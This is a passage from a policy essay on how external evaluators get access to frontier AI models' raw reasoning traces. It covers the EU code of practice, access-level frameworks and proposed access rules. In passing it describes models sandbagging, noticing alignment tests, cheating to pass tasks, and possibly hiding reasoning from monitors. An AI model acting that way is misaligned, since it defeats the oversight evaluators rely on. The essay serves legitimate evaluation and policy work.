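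The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. Evaluators often get far less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and that both Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days.

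Under the code, developers also can't store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and the model's outputs without the evaluator's express permission. OpenAI would therefore need METR's consent to keep copies, as it could through the endpoint METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Once a model is on the market, the developer can delay or block an evaluator's findings for at most 30 business days, outside exceptional cases. By contrast, OpenAI's sample contract terms require OpenAI's written approval and keep most information confidential for two years. But the 30-day limit is in the rules on testing after release, so it may not protect an evaluator who finds something alarming in an unreleased model's traces.

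Developers must also tell the EU's AI Office what access they gave their own evaluation teams and what access they gave external evaluators. The AI Office should therefore be able to see when a developer's staff read raw traces and its external evaluators did not. The public may never learn this, because developers only have to publish a summary of what they report to the Office, and only if the summary is necessary to assess or reduce risk.

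### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on traces. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list either.

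The AI Act applies to these companies' advanced models on the EU market whether or not they sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that following the code gives signatories more legal certainty and less paperwork than proving compliance in other ways. Meta can propose its own method of assessing risk, which might not include giving anyone access to its traces.

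The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They allow it to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

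The Commission could therefore ask a developer what reasoning its evaluators saw. Punishing a developer for withholding traces would be harder, because the developer could argue about what "appropriate" means. More precise guidance would help, and Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops responsible AI guidance, has asked for later versions of the code to include more detail on external evaluations, along with legal protection for evaluators. The experts who led the drafting suggested reviewing the safety chapter about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.

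### Do raw traces count as shallow or deep access?

Charnock and colleagues tried to make the code's wording more concrete. They sorted the ways of examining a model into three access levels and matched each level to one of the standards in the code's definition of "appropriate".

| Access level | What it adds | Standard in the code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Querying the model before release, including versions from different points in training and versions without safeguards; reading raw traces | "Best practice" | Minor updates or low-risk models |
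| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning the model; seeing the probability it gives each possible next token | "State of the art" | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3, white-box | Full access to activations; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own measure of success | "More innovative" methods | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the tests |

Raw traces are in AL1, the shallowest level, because they are text the model writes, and evaluators can read them without looking inside the network. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the code probably requires signatories to provide traces before release, since evaluators already get chains of thought after release under the code, and earlier access would carry similar security risks and costs. They treat AL1 as the minimum the code allows.

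This is a reasonable reading, although an unreleased model's traces are probably more useful to a competitor. The study also covers only tests of dangerous capabilities, which depend on traces less than tests of propensity do. If raw traces are part of the minimum for testing what a model can do, the case for providing them is even stronger for testing whether it schemes.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a later report written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It uses the same three levels but puts raw traces in AL2 and gives AL1 evaluators only final outputs and the model's pattern of refusals. Because the two reports define AL1 differently, a developer could accurately report "AL1 access" whether it had shown evaluators every raw trace or none.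 Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on a common vocabulary, and a good first step would be to agree on which level includes raw traces.

The RUSI report also has a matrix rating the security risks of each type of access as low, medium or high. For access to a model's outputs, it rates the risk of model theft as medium, because someone could use the outputs for distillation. It rates the risk of accidental exposure as low and that of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as high. Overall, it ranks access to outputs among the least risky types. However, one row covers everything from final answers to raw traces, so the matrix doesn't show how much risk the traces add. The ratings come from published research, known incidents and workshops with experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

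### Other proposals

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for external evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This wording could cover raw traces in a test for scheming, but a developer and an evaluator could disagree about whether the test needs them.

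In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2, which involves more access to non-public information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

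An evaluator could have excellent access to traces and still provide little assurance. METR read many of GPT-5's raw traces but had to rely on OpenAI's statement that training had not put direct pressure on them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. That might work for financial records, but with traces it would leave evaluators relying on summaries, which is the problem that access to the raw text is meant to solve.

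OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers evaluators traces "where they are needed to assess deception, sandbagging, or evaluation awareness", and OpenAI decides when they are needed. Under this policy, METR received raw traces from GPT-5.6 Sol, but Apollo, which mainly tests for deception and sandbagging, did not.

| Proposal | Position on raw traces |
|---|---|
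| EU code, before release | Required "as appropriate" |
| EU code, after release | Required "if available", with exemptions |
| Charnock and colleagues | Part of the minimum level of access |
| AEF-1, as Charnock and colleagues describe it | Not named; evaluators need "sufficient technical access" |
| Brundage and colleagues | General call for deep access that matches the level of assurance |
| Hurel and colleagues | Classified as AL2, but not required |
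| OpenAI | Offered where OpenAI considers them necessary |

### Four possible rules

None of these proposals would give every evaluator the same view of every developer's models. Four simpler rules might come closer.

| Rule | Distillation risk | Cost | Freedom to publish | Power to make results comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish all raw traces | High | Little engineering, but a large commercial cost | Complete | High at first, but lower if developers polish the traces |
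| Every accredited evaluator gets the same endpoint | Moderate | Moderate | Depends on the contract | High |
| Evaluators read traces only in a secure setting | Low | High | Weak | Limited |
| Every report states what reasoning the evaluator saw and gives results with and without it | None added | Low | Requires permission to describe the access | Moderate |

Publishing every trace would end disputes over who may quote what and let any researcher check an evaluator's conclusions. But competitors could collect as much training material as they could pay for. Developers would also face pressure to make the traces presentable, which is why the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend public disclosure. If several developers gave in to that pressure, the traces would become worse evidence for everyone. Anthropic and xAI have already replaced full reasoning with summaries, so they would probably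 resist this rule more than any of the other proposed rules.

Developers could publish a random sample instead. The EU code already requires them to send the AI Office at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Including the raw traces would make it harder for a developer to show only flattering examples. But five traces are too few to estimate how often a behavior occurs. If 10% of a model's traces contained a plan to deceive, a random sample of five would include none of them about 59% of the time.

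A common endpoint would improve comparisons the most. With the same endpoint for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, Apollo could have measured for itself whether evaluation awareness had risen. If Google and Anthropic provided equivalent endpoints, Apollo could run one test on all three companies' models and read the reasoning in the same form. Apollo would also need models at a similar stage of development and enough time to use the access.

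The risk of distillation would grow with the number of evaluators. If each independently had a 1% chance of leaking traces in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five evaluators and 18% with twenty. But traces from safety tests often make poor training material. Apollo ran Astra 10,000 times on one data-labelling task, and a competitor would gain little from training a model on thousands of nearly identical traces. Traces from METR's long software tasks would be more useful for training, so developers would have more reason to limit how long evaluators keep them.

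Someone would also have to decide who counts as accredited. The EU code lists possible qualifications, such as a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work experience, and requires evaluators to protect confidential information. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, overseen by a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Without standard terms, evaluators using a common endpoint would still have publication rights as unequal as they are now.

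Proposals for uniform access would also need to address restrictions on monitors. If every developer asked evaluators to use only its own models as monitors, as OpenAI asked METR, an evaluator would need a different monitor for each company, and differences between the monitors could be mistaken for differences between the tested models. An evaluator could instead run an open-weight monitor on its own computers. This monitor might miss more than the best closed models, but the evaluator could use it on every developer's traces without sending them to a competitor.

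Limiting access to a secure setting would give developers the most protection. Hurel and colleagues suggest environments from which evaluators can't export data, along with session logs, access that expires automatically and a ban on "distillation-style" data collection. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. METR learned a lot this way during its six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

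But METR was studying one incident, and routine testing in secure rooms would be slow. The evaluator might have to use the developer's monitor and search tools. Session logs could also reveal what the evaluator was looking for, which is hard to reconcile with the EU code's ban on analysing test inputs and outputs without permission. Evaluators would probably need approval to take any quotation out of the room, and they couldn't compare two developers' traces side by side. It would help to agree beforehand that evaluators can always take certain counts out, such as how often a model mentions being tested.

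Under the last rule, an evaluator would state whether it read raw traces, summaries or nothing, and for how many runs. It would also state whether the developer selected the transcripts, which monitor read them and whether the developer could veto quotations. This rule would not give anyone new access, so it adds no risk of distillation. Suppose an evaluator runs 900 tests over three days but can read traces only from the 600 it runs on two of those days. If 90 of those traces mention a test, the rate is 15%. A reader who didn't know about the missing traces might divide 90 by 900 and get 10%.

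To report results with and without the reasoning, an evaluator would first score each run from the actions and answers alone. A different person, or a fresh run of the monitor, would then score it with the trace. The score without the trace comes first because someone who has read a plan to cheat can't judge the code as if they hadn't. That score would measure the same thing for every developer, including those that share no traces, and comparing it with the second score would show what was missed without the trace.

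Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI uses as an example, shows why readers need both scores and reasoning traces. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might stop its deployment or cause it to lose some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on another sandbagging task, so its answers showed almost no sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of those samples, its traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs. That suspicion is a reason to be cautious about concluding from the scores that the model is honest.

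Evaluators already report some results in more than one way. According to the playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from cheating. Publishing both figures lets readers see how much the estimate depends on the reviewers' judgement.

The playbook's list of what reports should contain includes the reasoning setting, the tools, the budget and the checks for sandbagging, but not what reasoning the evaluator could read. This omission is strange because the playbook argues that a difference in scores should reflect the models, not a change in measurement. Giving an evaluator raw traces for one model and summaries for another changes how the models are measured.

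Under a disclosure rule, a developer could still refuse access, and the report would state that the evaluator saw no reasoning. Scores produced without traces would remain comparable, but they would miss many of the motives that evaluators want to study. Contracts could also prevent disclosure, since OpenAI's sample terms treat the contract itself as confidential. Developers that follow the EU code already have to tell the AI Office what access evaluators had, so publishing the same description would take very little extra work.

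Developers and evaluators should adopt the disclosure rule now, because it takes little effort and doesn't depend on any accreditation scheme. It should lead to a common endpoint for propensity tests, where traces make the most difference. Secure rooms make more sense for incidents and for unreleased models whose traces would be especially useful to a competitor. The case for making all traces public is weak, since qualified evaluators can do most of the checking with less risk.

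### Different formats and known readers

A common rule could define a raw trace for every developer as all the working text a model produces before any other system shortens or rewrites it. This definition could apply even though developers' traces differ. One model may write long English paragraphs while another uses compressed notes, and some models reason again between actions. These differences are one objection to any common rule, because identical endpoints wouldn't make the traces equally informative.

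That definition would fail if a model did much of its reasoning without writing. A better rule might be that external evaluators can see whatever reasoning the developer's own evaluation team sees. The EU code is similar in that it applies the same list of possible types of access to internal and external teams. Such a rule would still apply if the format of the reasoning changed, but it wouldn't help if the developer couldn't read the reasoning either.

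Another objection is that models could write differently if their traces always had readers. Gemini 4 Argon has already greeted the evaluators reading its trace, and a law guaranteeing access would give future models more evidence that someone is reading. But models can already learn from public documents that developers monitor their reasoning, so a few more readers may make little difference.

The bigger concern is still that developers will train their next models not to produce embarrassing passages in their traces. The EU code partly addresses this by forbidding developers to train on evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. But a developer could write its own examples of the same behaviour and train on those, so an access rule would not replace a commitment not to shape traces through training.

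### Why access to internals may also be necessary

The most serious objection is that traces are becoming less informative. A rule that takes years to negotiate might give evaluators equal access to traces that are short, empty or under the model's control. Some evaluators have therefore argued for access to models' internals as well.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), co-written by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, argues against relying on queries alone. In Hurel and colleagues' summary, evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice of inputs can bias the results, and they may misidentify what caused a model's behaviour. Apollo's inconclusive test of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the last problem, which Anthropic investigated by intervening inside the network.

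Evaluators with access to activations could also use probes. To build one, researchers record a model's activations while it gives answers they know to be honest or dishonest, then train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. They can then run the classifier on new answers, including those with no written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues suggest that probes may help detect sandbagging, but report that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

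Access to a model's internals carries more risk than access to its traces. The RUSI matrix rates the risk of model theft as high for such access, because internals include the weights. Developers could reduce this risk by running an evaluator's probes on their own servers and returning only the results, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer to run the probes properly.

Internals are also harder to compare across models. A person can read Claude's and Gemini's traces and look for the same plan in both, but a probe trained on Claude's activations won't work on Gemini's. An evaluator would have to build and check a separate probe for each model, and might need the traces to find examples of dishonesty for training. Access to internals would therefore help most with judging a single model, particularly one whose traces have become too short to be informative.
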